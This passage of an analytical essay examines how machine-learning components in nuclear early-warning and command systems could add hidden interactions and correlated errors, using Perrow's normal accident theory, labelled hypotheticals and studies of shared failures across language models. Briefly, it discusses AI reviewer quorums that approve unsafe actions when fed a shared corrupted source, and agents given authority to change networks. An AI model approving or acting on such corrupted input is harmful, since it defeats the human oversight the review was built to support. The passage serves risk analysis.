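Commanders want conventional and nuclear forces to work more closely together. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025) quotes Cotton as saying in October 2024 that superiority in AI and information technology "allows for more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Correll promised to continue integrating the two in his written answers before confirmation, published in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions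 for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. He added that Strategic Command and Space Command were working together on the requirements for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, including those for threat warning and attack assessment. Shared requirements bring missile defense and nuclear warning closer together, though they do not necessarily mean shared software.

An invented example shows how the indirect route could work. During a conventional war, an image-recognition model marks several vehicles as mobile missile launchers leaving their base. An analyst uses a language model to summarize this and other reports, and the summary leads a president's advisers to believe that the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike. When a warning satellite then sends an ambiguous signal, the advisers take it as confirmation. The warning system contains no AI. Humans make every decision, so a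 ban on AI launch decisions would not apply to any of these steps.

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to detect objects in surveillance data, and federal agencies are already trying out language models. Shanahan is particularly concerned that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading, because an assessment can pass between offices without any note of how it was produced. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Staff officers have always selected and summarized information for leaders, and he accepts that some of the effects may differ little from those before AI. A year later, in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026) made this indirect influence his main message, arguing that it might matter more than any direct authority over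 weapons.

AI may also be entering nuclear command through "left of launch" operations, American planners' term for efforts to stop an enemy's missiles before they fly, through cyberattack, sabotage or strikes on launchers. In The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, Daniel Boguslaw draws on contracts and commanders' statements to argue that AI is entering the systems that predict a launch and identify what to attack. If he is right, a model's error could start a confrontation before warning satellites had anything to detect. His evidence is stronger on the direction of development than on what any nuclear command now uses.

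### Whether AI has a material role

Some analysts think this concern is largely misplaced. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that militaries are adopting AI quickly but not for nuclear decisions. Leaders do not want to give up the most important choice they could face, and authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share it. Nobody has data from a nuclear war to train a model on, and an enemy could try to manipulate the model's inputs. Nuclear planners also need AI less, because their targets are usually large and chosen in advance, while conventional forces have to find and strike moving targets.

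The commentary also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's People's Liberation Army, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. China's military is building a network that uses AI to combine data from its operational units, but the network is for conventional warfare. Xi's personal authority over nuclear weapons gives the army another reason to avoid delegating their use to a machine.

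The commentary makes a persuasive case against expecting any government to hand the launch decision to AI soon. Scharre and Depp's account of Pentagon priorities supports it, and so does Perry World House's argument that military organizations absorb new technology slowly. The legal part is weaker because the commentary treats section 1638 and the Biden–Xi agreement as prohibitions on autonomous nuclear decisions, when section 1638 is a statement of policy that uses the word "should" and the agreement is a political commitment.

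The case is also much weaker for warning than for launch. Warning officers have to find a few real missiles among many false signals, and conventional forces want AI for this sort of problem. The Northrop Grumman and Defense Innovation Unit projects both address it. The Chinese procurement study cannot settle the matter either, because an army is unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear work. A request for better sensor software also would not count as a request for AI in nuclear decisions.

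Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony six months earlier about adopting AI in the "nuclear systems architecture", unless "directly" excludes planning and support tools. Williams, writing a year after Shanahan, says AI is already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise, including intelligence analysis and decision support, but she does not identify a particular nuclear system. They disagree partly about what counts as part of the nuclear system.

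Because of secrecy, outsiders cannot establish whether any American warning center already uses machine learning to filter data, how much authority NC3's cyber defenses have to act on their own, or what Russian and Chinese warning systems contain. Even officials with access to the nuclear systems might not know which of the intelligence reports they receive have passed through an AI model.

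## How learned components add unplanned interactions

Outsiders cannot inspect the software in a missile-warning center, so they have to infer how a learned component would affect interactive complexity from how such software works. A simple example is a classifier, a model that takes in measurements of an event and scores the possible explanations. Suppose that one sits between the ground processing of satellite data and the officers at NORAD, and scores each hot spot as a missile launch or as something harmless.

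### Perrow's eight indicators

Perrow's tanker exploded because an oil tank happened to adjoin a pump room, and closeness is the first of his indicators. A neural network, the usual kind of learned classifier, creates a similar closeness in software by combining its inputs from the first step. A hand-written rule about brightness uses the satellite's temperature only if a programmer includes it, but a network that receives both can produce a score that depends on both. If the satellites in the training recordings happened to run warm during most of the launches, the classifier might give a launch a lower score when the satellite was cold, although nobody had chosen that.

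*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes research that found this kind of hidden dependence in image classifiers. The classifiers use some features that people cannot see but that predict the right label even in new sets of images. Engineers can train a classifier to work without them, but it becomes less accurate. A warning center trying to miss as few launches as possible may therefore keep these features.

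A classifier creates a common-mode connection when several systems use its scores. If attack assessment, missile defense and an intelligence summary all draw on one classifier, a single wrong score reaches all three. Conventional software can also serve many users, so this hazard comes from how planners connect the model rather than how it works inside. Separate models might also share errors, which would be an additional hazard.

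A classifier also ties together subsystems that separate teams maintain. It is trained on data as the ground software delivered them at the time. If another team later changes how that software subtracts background heat, the inputs no longer match the training data, which researchers call distribution shift. The classifier's behaviour then changes even though nobody has changed the classifier itself. In *Technology and tactics* (2026), Assaad and Williams, two engineers at the Australian National University, point out that an error in one element of an AI system can set off other errors with no direct relation between cause and effect, so finding the source takes time.

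Substitution need not get harder, because officers can switch back to the old rule-based software if the center keeps it running. It becomes harder if a budget office retires that software or if the people who can read raw sensor data leave.

Training can create a feedback loop. When officers examine an event and record it as harmless, the record becomes training data for the next version of the model. If they judged it harmless partly because the current model gave it a low score, the next version learns partly from the current model's output, and each release can entrench a mistake without new evidence.

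Williams and Yampolskiy describe a related problem that engineers had with adaptive controllers in the 1970s and 1980s. These controllers continually adjust their own model of the machine they control. During long steady operation, the inputs varied too little to determine the model's parameters, which drifted until the controller suddenly began to oscillate. The oscillation supplied varied data again, and the controller settled. If developers retrain a warning classifier on years of data without attacks, its scoring of attacks could drift in the same way, but only an attack would supply the missing data.

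Developers who know about these problems will add controls, such as a score below which the display leaves an event out, or a monitor for unusual inputs. These controls can interact. If the monitor lowers the score of anything unlike the training data to prevent false alarms, the display could leave out a real attack, because a real attack could be the event least like the training data. An accident of the kind Perrow most liked to cite happened in 1966 at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. According to Dulac and colleagues, a piece of zirconium fitted as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

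Officers in the warning chain already work from indirect information, and a classifier's score is even more indirect. Classifiers commonly give scores between 0 and 1, which look like probabilities. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of simulated launches and harmless events, and nine in ten of the events scoring 0.9 are launches. In service, harmless events vastly outnumber launches. If one event in 100,000 were a real launch, an event scoring 0.9 would have about a 1 in 11,000 chance of being one (odds of 9 × 1/99,999). An officer who read the score as a 90 percent chance of attack would overstate the danger by a factor of about 10,000. Developers can correct for this, but they need an estimate of how often real attacks occur, and there is no record from which to make one.

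The last indicator is limited understanding of the process. Perrow found it in chemical plants, which transform materials rather than assemble them. Engineers there generally know what works but sometimes do not know why, and small failures can spread unexpectedly. Training a model is a similar transformation. Because developers have to simulate attacks, a classifier may also learn some quirk of the simulator, such as plumes that are slightly too smooth. It would then pass every test that used the same simulator. Assaad and Williams raise a similar worry about models trained on an adversary's peacetime movements, because such data contains few examples of a country preparing for war. They add that nobody may be able to test such a system realistically until leaders have acted on its advice.

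Almost any learned classifier involves mixed inputs, dependence on upstream software, indirect scores and limited understanding. Planners have much more choice about the other four indicators.

### A hypothetical case in which no part fails

The following case is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. An infrared satellite watches a region where sunlit cloud sometimes looks faintly like a rocket plume. The ground software measures brightness, and its specification allows an error of up to 5 percent. A routine update changes the average error from 1 percent too low to 2 percent too high. The new version passes its tests.

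These measurements go to a classifier, whose score for the cloud rises from 0.45 to 0.55. The classifier still meets its specification, which sets error rates on a library of recordings made before the update. Infrared officers receive an alert only when a score reaches 0.8, so no alert appears on their screens.

A radar then picks up debris from an old rocket but cannot identify it. A fusion program starts from even odds that the object is a missile and looks up the last ten infrared scores for the area. It converts each score *s* into odds, *s*/(1 − *s*), and multiplies them. Before the update, each score of 0.45 would have contributed odds of about 0.82, and ten of them would have given about 7 to 1 against a missile. After the update, each score of 0.55 contributes odds of about 1.22, and ten of them give about 7 to 1 in favor. The officers assessing the attack see a radar track labeled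 "confirmed by infrared". They telephone the infrared officers for an explanation, but those officers see nothing unusual on their screens.

Multiplying the odds is correct for ten independent pieces of evidence, but these ten readings were all of the same cloud, so the fusion program had always counted the same evidence ten times. The program met its specification, and its developers had tested it on simulated launches in which the noise varied randomly from one reading to the next. While the cloud scored below 0.5, the repeated counting only made the program too confident in a correct answer, so nobody had a reason to look for the error.

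The infrared officers' position resembles NORAD's in June 1980, when its own display did not show the missiles it was reporting to other command posts. A false confirmation like this would probably end the same way, with a conference and a search for other evidence. It would be more dangerous during a crisis, or if the officers had come to rely on the fusion program.

Perrow's definition of a normal accident requires failures that interact, so it excludes accidents in which no part failed. The engineer Nancy Leveson later built a theory around such accidents. In *Nuclear command-and-control in the Millennials era*, Peter Hayes (2015) applied the idea on a larger scale, arguing that the American and Soviet command systems were coupled during the Cold War into a "system of systems" that could have failed catastrophically even if everything inside each country's system had worked.

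Machine learning explains only part of the failure in the hypothetical case. A hand-written brightness rule would also have responded to the update, and the fusion program's mistake was in ordinary code. But an engineer could have predicted the rule's response by reading it. To predict the classifier's response, someone would have had to run it on new data and examine scores too low to cause an alert. That check takes little effort, and a careful team might well do it. However, Perrow warned that what an operator should have done often becomes clear only after the event.

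### Normal accident theory applied to AI, 2016 to 2019

The first detailed arguments that AI would cause normal accidents concerned weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) considered weapons that would select and attack targets without a person's approval. He argued that engineers cannot map every interaction of a complex system with itself, its operators and its surroundings, so testing will always leave some failures undiscovered. With heavy use, even improbable failures become likely. Military systems face a further difficulty because opponents hide their own systems and try to deceive the other side's.

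Scharre's main evidence came from the Patriot air-defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado, which the system misclassified as a missile. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft failed, and the operator accepted the classification. Before the second shootdown, a Patriot battery reported a nonexistent ballistic missile, probably because of interference between radars. The operator brought the battery to "ready" without realizing, or remembering, that in its current mode it would then fire automatically. The missile it fired hit a US Navy F/A-18, and Army investigators never established why it had homed in on that aircraft. These were two of only 11 Patriot engagements in the war, but with 60 batteries deployed and 41,000 coalition sorties, there were millions of opportunities for such an error.

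By Perrow's standard, the second case is a much better example than the first. In the first, the identification equipment had performed badly in many exercises, and the Army had not fixed it. *Machine Failing* rejects the label "normal" for an earlier Patriot failure on similar grounds. Specialists knew that the system's tracking lost precision when it ran for too long, and they had already written a patch. Scharre's nuclear example, the Soviet false alarm of 1983, is closer to the warning chain. Reflected sunlight set off the alarm, which he classifies as an unanticipated interaction with the environment.

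The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) extended the argument to machine learning in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), which warned that learned systems were especially prone to hidden interactions. It said that even the people running a neural network did not fully understand its logic, nobody could formally prove how it would behave, its outputs were partly random, and interpretability, the study of what a model has learned, was "in its infancy". The report also doubted that human-machine teams would be enough to prevent unintended harm.

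In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) drew on both works, crediting the UNIDIR paper to John Borrie. He went further than they did, concluding that emerging AI systems met all of the criteria for normal accidents and that many might be more prone to them than nuclear power or aviation. He made an exception for cases where slow human organizations act on a model's output, because they have time to notice its errors. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas (2019) applied the argument to diplomacy and concluded that promises of "meaningful human control" over military AI were largely inadequate.

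Scharre, Maas and UNIDIR all use Perrow's term "normal accident" more loosely than he did. Scharre and Maas apply it to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and UNIDIR cites Chernobyl, but Perrow excluded both. Maas also uses "common-mode failure" to mean uncertainty about where an error began, whereas Perrow meant that several parts depend on one. Their broad warning still holds, but some of the disasters they cite to support it are not normal accidents under Perrow's theory.

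### Testing the older technical claims

UNIDIR's claim about proofs is now too strong. Researchers can prove limited properties of some neural networks, such as that small enough changes to a particular input will not alter the output. Such a proof would help against the shifted brightness readings in the hypothetical case, but it could not show that simulated attacks resemble real ones. UNIDIR's claim about randomness also needs qualification. Training usually involves chance, and language models often generate words partly at random, but a trained classifier normally gives the same score for the same input.

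Interpretability methods have also advanced and can trace some of the computation inside large models, but they still cannot turn a large network into rules that an engineer could check line by line. Assaad and Williams still describe complex AI systems as black boxes in 2026, but they support this with papers from 2005 and 2019, so their article is weak evidence about the newest methods.

Tools that explain a system's failures can create new problems. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a simulated household robot that explained its failures correctly about 90 percent of the time and helped inexperienced users fix them. But they compare a faulty explanation tool to the two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island that gave conflicting readings. A display that only reports a fault may be safer than one that presents the wrong cause as certain.

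The concern about distribution shift has held up best. Assaad and Williams regard unrepresentative inputs as a serious problem for current models, and they also identify a complication that the earlier writers missed. Sensor data, intelligence reports and news arrive with different delays, so a fused assessment may treat information from different times as simultaneous. They analysed a hypothetical decision-support system and did not run an experiment, so their work does not show how often such errors would occur.

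They also argue that the danger is limited, because an AI system can surprise its users only within its purpose and capabilities. A classifier that only produces a number, for example, cannot call a bomber base. But this limit applies to the component, and in the hypothetical case the harm came from how another program used the number.

AI agents can do much more than fixed classifiers, including using software tools and acting over many steps. In nuclear command, this matters mainly for autonomous cyber defense, where an agent might need permission to change the network it protects. A fixed classifier can pass an error along existing connections, but an agent with that permission could create new connections.

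### How AI could remove interactions

The hand-written software that a classifier would replace also has hidden interactions. Warning programs accumulate exceptions over the years, such as those for forest fires, sun glint or a satellite with a noisy detector, and a programmer who adds another may not know how it will affect the rest. Maas cites an estimate of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of commercial code as a reason to worry about AI, but replacing many thousands of lines of rules with one trained model could remove many of those errors.

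Conventional automation also produced the false alarms that worry people most. A classifier trained on many recordings of reflected sunlight might have given the Soviet warning of 1983 a low score. NORAD's routine messages had contained the same zeros for months before June 1980, so software that monitored them could have flagged the first message with a two in it. A simple programmed check could also have caught that fault, but only if somebody had thought of it. An anomaly detector can catch faults that nobody has imagined, which are the ones normal accident theory is about. It cannot distinguish a fault from an attack, since both are unusual, so a person would still have to find out which had occurred.

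AI might also help operators understand a failure in progress. Scharre recounts that the control room at Three Mile Island had some 2,000 alarms. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. A program that compared all the readings and suggested a stuck valve might have saved much of the core. Software that grouped scattered reports by likely cause could similarly help warning officers. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in early warning could help prevent nuclear escalation, provided people understand its risks better. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) predicts that the use of AI will grow because it can assess huge amounts of intelligence data quickly.

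This is a strong case, and Perrow's theory doesn't rule it out. Perrow thought many industrial processes had probably started out complex and tightly coupled, then become safer as engineers gained experience and improved the designs. Dulac and colleagues add that the most cost-effective safety measures often make a system simpler. Maas is more pessimistic, but he notes that designers can reconfigure AI more easily than a nuclear power plant, and he suggests that future models might detect signs of failure in other AI systems.

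Whether a model makes the system simpler or more complex depends largely on what engineers remove when they add it. Replacing a complicated set of rules with a model can simplify the system, but adding a model while keeping the rules preserves every old interaction and creates new ones. Connecting systems that used to be separate usually adds complexity too. Hayes doubted that US Pacific Command would ever get all its services' and allies' networks to work together smoothly, because joining unlike systems creates new properties that disrupt the networks again.

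Engineers would need to retest the whole chain after any upstream change, and the tests would need to cover scores too low to cause an alert. They would also need to document what a score means and which programs may combine it with others. Officers would need a route to the raw data that bypasses the model, like the direct sensor lines that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Developers would need to keep the model's own outputs out of its training data unless someone had confirmed them by other means.

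An AI tool that monitors the sensors for faults and reports them to a technician could meet these conditions fairly easily, and would probably make the warning chain easier to understand. A classifier that discards tracks before an officer sees them would probably make the chain harder to understand, even if it made fewer mistakes than the software it replaced.

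## Correlated errors across redundant warning channels

A second warning channel adds evidence only to the extent that its mistakes are independent of the first channel's. In the hypothetical sunlit cloud case, a fusion program treated ten readings of one cloud as ten pieces of evidence. Officers could make a similar mistake without such a program by counting an infrared alarm and a radar alarm as separate evidence when a single fault had caused both. Learned components make shared errors a greater concern because models from different companies often give the same wrong answers.

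### What a shared cause does to a double alarm

Suppose that each of two channels has a probability *p* = 0.001 of giving a false alarm in any hour, or about nine a year. If the channels err independently, the probability that both give a false alarm in the same hour is *p*² = 0.000001, or about once in 114 years.

Now suppose that a fraction *c* of each channel's false alarms comes from a cause that also sets off the other channel. The joint probability becomes

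*cp* + ((1 − *c*)*p*)²

The first term covers alarms with a shared cause, and the second covers coincidences among the rest. If *c* = 0.1, the two terms are 0.0001 and 0.00000081, so the total is about 0.0001. A double false alarm is now a hundred times as likely and would happen about every 14 months. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model and *c* the beta factor. These values are illustrative, not estimates for any real warning system.

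Bayes' rule converts these rates into a degree of belief. Let the prior probability of an attack be one in a million in the same hour, or a little under 1 percent a year, and let each channel detect 99 percent of real attacks. Both channels then detect an attack with probability 0.99², or about 0.98. After two alarms, the probability that an attack is under way is very nearly

(0.98 × 0.000001) / (0.98 × 0.000001 + joint false-alarm probability)

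| | Independent channels | One false alarm in ten has a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a double false alarm in an hour | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Average time between double false alarms | 114 years | 14 months |
| Belief in attack after one alarm | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Belief in attack after two alarms | 50% | 1% |

Once one channel has given a false alarm, the other has about a one-in-ten chance of giving one too, instead of the one in a thousand expected if the channels were independent. The second alarm therefore loses most of its value as evidence of an attack. An officer who knows this can allow for it, but procedures that assume independence are dangerous because they would lead the officer to see a 50 percent chance of attack when the real chance was 1 percent.

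In a crisis, with a prior probability of attack of one in a thousand, two alarms would justify 99.9 percent confidence in an attack if the channels were independent and 91 percent if they were not. These figures look closer together, but the lack of independence raises the chance that the alarm is false from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 11.

Adding warning channels does not remove the risk of correlated errors. The probability that three independent channels would all give false alarms in the same hour is one in a billion, but if a shared cause affects all three, the probability stays at about 1 in 10,000. Shared causes can also make channels miss the same attacks. If two channels each miss 1 percent of attacks independently, both miss 1 attack in 10,000, but if a tenth of each channel's misses have a shared cause, both miss about 1 in 900.

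It is hard to show that *c* is small enough to ignore. In the two-channel example, coincidences outnumber shared causes only if fewer than about one false alarm in a thousand has a shared cause. To be 95 percent confident of that, engineers would have to investigate some 3,000 false alarms and find no shared cause. At the rate American duty officers conferred about possible threats in 1979 and 1980, collecting that many would take 30 years. The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued similarly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently at the very high reliability needed when lives depend on them.

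### Where separate channels meet

Engineers struggled with common-cause failure long before machine learning. In *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems*, Watson and Edwards (1979) studied the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries and reported general difficulty in assessing how such failures affect safety systems with backups. Learned components add several more ways for two warning channels to depend on the same thing.

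| What the channels share | How both could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Base model | Two contractors adapt the same pretrained model, and both versions keep its weaknesses |
| Simulated training data | One missile simulator supplies both the infrared and the radar examples, with one mistaken assumption about the missile |
| Labelling | The same analysts decide which past events were harmless, and they misjudge one kind |
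| Vendor | One company uses the same preparatory code and the same test library for both models |
| Fusion software | A fault after the data streams merge alters the results of both |
| Upstream feed | Both channels rely on one list of expected space launches, and the list is out of date |

AI agents that approve one another's actions can be linked in similar ways. He and Yu (2026) note in *The Honest Quorum Problem* that nominally separate reviewers may also share prompts, reference documents, software tools and the provider's servers.

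Dual phenomenology, the use of two kinds of sensor, still prevents shared false alarms from events that only one of them detects, such as sun glint. But a space launch produces both heat and a radar echo. If the same analysts labeled the training examples for both classifiers and included too few launches of that type, both could mistake one for a missile attack even though the sensors worked correctly.

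### Separately written programs

The classic test of independence used a problem close to missile warning. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson examined N-version programming, a method in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system acts on the majority answer. The method's promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

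Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a hypothetical anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor, and it had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the output with that of a program they had good reason to trust. They estimated that a million unusual radar events corresponded to about 20 years of operation.

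Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Programs written by different people at two universities still shared faults, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make the same mistakes in those parts.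 Testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

Redundancy still helped a great deal. By their counts, an average program failed on about 700 cases in a million. At least two programs in a randomly chosen trio failed together on about 37, so a majority vote would have cut failures roughly nineteenfold. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been only about one such joint failure per million cases. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have gotten a real improvement but greatly overestimated it.

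The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result applied to other problems. Advocates of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of them of misdescribing it. For nuclear warning, the experiment is most useful as proof that programs can share errors without sharing code or data and without using machine learning.

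### Language models that fail together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the same effect on a much larger scale, comparing 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same one a third of the time if they picked at random. They did so about 60 percent of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and ten possible answers to most questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

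Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A buyer who wants two independent warning channels and chooses the best model from each of two suppliers might therefore get the pair with the most similar mistakes. Buyers also can't rely on company names to tell whether models are independent. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

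The 60 percent figure cannot serve as *c* in the formula. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A classifier that reports only "attack" or "no attack" has one wrong answer available, so two mistaken classifiers always agree. For warning, the important number is how often both are wrong at once.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed together on 5.2 percent of the problems, whereas a statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted 2.3 percent. Checking pairs is therefore not enough when a system has three or more channels. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of a set of questions, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter. Those figures are consistent with all three being wrong together on a quarter of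 the questions or on none.

Chen's result rests on only 17 problems, so his 95 percent interval for the shared failure rate runs from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. If the answer key were wrong on a few problems, every model would also appear to fail them, and with so few cases that could matter. He found a similar rate, 7.9 percent, on programming tasks, where he graded the answers by running the code.

Forecasting is closer to threat assessment than mathematics is. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. All three models tended to overestimate the chance of an event. An intelligence officer who consulted a second or third model about an enemy's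 intentions might therefore get the same overestimate.

The correlation probably overstates how much the models' flaws have in common. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast, so the same outcome enters every model's error. Two forecasters who always said 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, even if neither was biased. The models were also old by 2026. The shared tendency to overestimate is better evidence of a common flaw, because it doesn't depend on the correlation.

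### How much agreement is excessive

Some of these findings shrink when researchers account for question difficulty. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and two models always get them right, while each gets 40 percent of the hard ones wrong. Each model is then wrong on 20 percent of the test, and multiplying the two rates suggests that both will be wrong on 4 percent. Both will actually be wrong on 8 percent, even though neither model has influenced the other and they share no flaw.

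Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this reasoning to the two sets of test questions that Kim and colleagues had used. They fitted a statistical model from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. Most of the apparent excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. They concluded that the amount of "excess" agreement depends on what the analyst expects independent models to do.

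Their second experiment complicates this conclusion. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the correlations looked like noise, but correlations appeared as they added models from other companies. Similar models get the same questions wrong, so the statistical method attributes their shared errors to the questions' difficulty. In the same way, a military laboratory that compared three classifiers trained on one simulator might conclude that certain launches were inherently difficult to recognize, even though a classifier with different training would have recognized them.

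Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models on ten benchmarks and found that shared errors were more common than chance would predict, even after allowing for how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted models in general. They measured how differently two models write by compressing their answers to open-ended questions separately and together, since similar texts compress better together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum possible agreement, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in how models work therefore seem to reduce shared errors without eliminating them.

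The choice of baseline matters less to an officer looking at two alarms than to a researcher. In the example with hard questions, the models are both wrong 8 percent of the time, and that is the figure to use in Bayes' rule. Knight and Leveson likewise wrote of their programs that in operation "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". The reason does matter to the engineer who has to fix the problem. If two classifiers share a flaw from their training, a different training set may help. If the event is ambiguous in infrared, another infrared classifier probably won't resolve the ambiguity, and only a different sensor can.

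### From language models to missile warning

It is uncertain how far these results apply to classifiers that process sensor data. Language models are trained on much of the same public text, and benchmark authors choose questions that are hard for these models. A warning classifier would probably be a smaller model trained on secret recordings of heat or radar echoes, and two such classifiers might have nothing in common except their purpose.

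*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), a study by researchers at the insurer Munich Re and its affiliate Hartford Steam Boiler, is closer to this case. The researchers trained several kinds of image classifier on the same pictures. The errors of two convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other methods, such as decision trees. Correlations were more widespread among language models that the researchers adapted to classify financial news. The difference suggests that sensor classifiers could be more independent than chatbots if their designers chose different methods. However, the researchers trained the image classifiers on only 2,000 pictures and did not try to make them accurate. Weak models can be wrong in many different ways, and the language-model results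 suggest that shared errors become more common as accuracy improves.

Missile warning also has features that could make shared errors worse. Recordings of missile launches are much scarcer than public text, and very few organizations can simulate an enemy's newest missile, so two contractors may have to rely on the same intelligence estimate of how brightly it burns. Language models may also summarize the reports that surround a warning, and the benchmark results apply more directly to that use.

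Using different models offers little protection if they all read the same false report. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) simulated three reviewers that approve an action when two of them agree. When all three shared a corrupted source, they approved an unsafe action 97.3 percent of the time if they were copies of the same simulated model and 96.8 percent of the time if they were different models. When each reviewer had a separate source and only one source was corrupted, the rate fell to 6.7 percent, whether or not the models differed.

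He and Yu programmed each simulated reviewer to fail with a chosen probability after receiving bad data. They used no real AI models, so the percentages follow from their assumptions and do not estimate how real models would behave. Real models might notice that a report was implausible. Separate sources also made the reviewers disagree more often, in about 91 percent of cases compared with 26 percent when they shared a source. Disagreement would give an officer a reason to investigate, much as the mismatched displays did in June 1980.

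### Ways to separate the channels

Training the two models on separate data is an obvious remedy. If one event in 10,000 is of a rare type and developers train ten models on the same 10,000 recordings, there is a 37 percent chance that the recordings contain no example of the rare event, in which case all ten models may get it wrong. If each model has its own 10,000 recordings, the chance that all ten sets lack an example falls to about 1 in 22,000, but this requires ten times as much data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) proved that, in the worst case, making such shared failures rarer requires more data whatever the training method.

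Developers who can't collect more data have to divide what they have, which may make each model less accurate but can still be worthwhile. If dividing the data in the earlier example doubled each channel's false-alarm rate to 0.002 but reduced the shared fraction from 10 percent to 1 percent, the probability of a double false alarm would fall from about 0.0001 to 0.000024. Officers would, however, have to deal with about twice as many single false alarms.

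Separate data on nuclear attacks would have to come from separate simulators, written by teams with different assumptions about the enemy's missiles. A government would have to pay for the same expensive work twice and stop the teams from comparing notes, even though comparing notes is how they would discover their mistakes.

Using sensors that rely on different physics is a stronger remedy because it can remove the ambiguity itself. The extra sensors cost money, the second one needs time to detect the missile, and the benefit lasts only while the two data streams stay separate. A designer who merges them early to get a more accurate combined score loses some of the independence that the second sensor provided. Officers could instead receive two separate judgements and the raw data behind each, but this would give them more work during an alarm.

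A third possibility is to keep one channel free of learned components. Even if its rules produced five times as many false alarms as the learned channel, the probability of both channels giving a false alarm in the same hour would be 0.000005 if they were truly independent, a twentieth of the rate for two learned channels with a shared fraction of 10 percent. The command would have to maintain old software and keep people who understand it, and the rules might miss a new kind of missile. Conventional programs can also fail together, as Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 of them showed, so a rule-based channel would need its own specification as well as its own code.

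The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that writing *N* versions of a program used to cost about *N* times as much as writing one, and that language models have greatly reduced the price. People have begun to generate many versions from one specification. For a warning system, the savings might not be worthwhile if one language model wrote every version, since its misunderstandings could appear in all of them.

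Engineers can also look for shared failures directly by running both channels on the same library of difficult events and counting how often both fail. They could then use that rate in the fusion software instead of an assumption of independence. Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers identify common ways for components to fail and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the components different. When nobody knows whether two channels share a source, He and Yu recommend assuming that they do. None of these checks would reveal a mistake that the test library also contains. Officers can also check both channels, but only if they have the time and information to disagree.

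### Sagan's problem of redundancy

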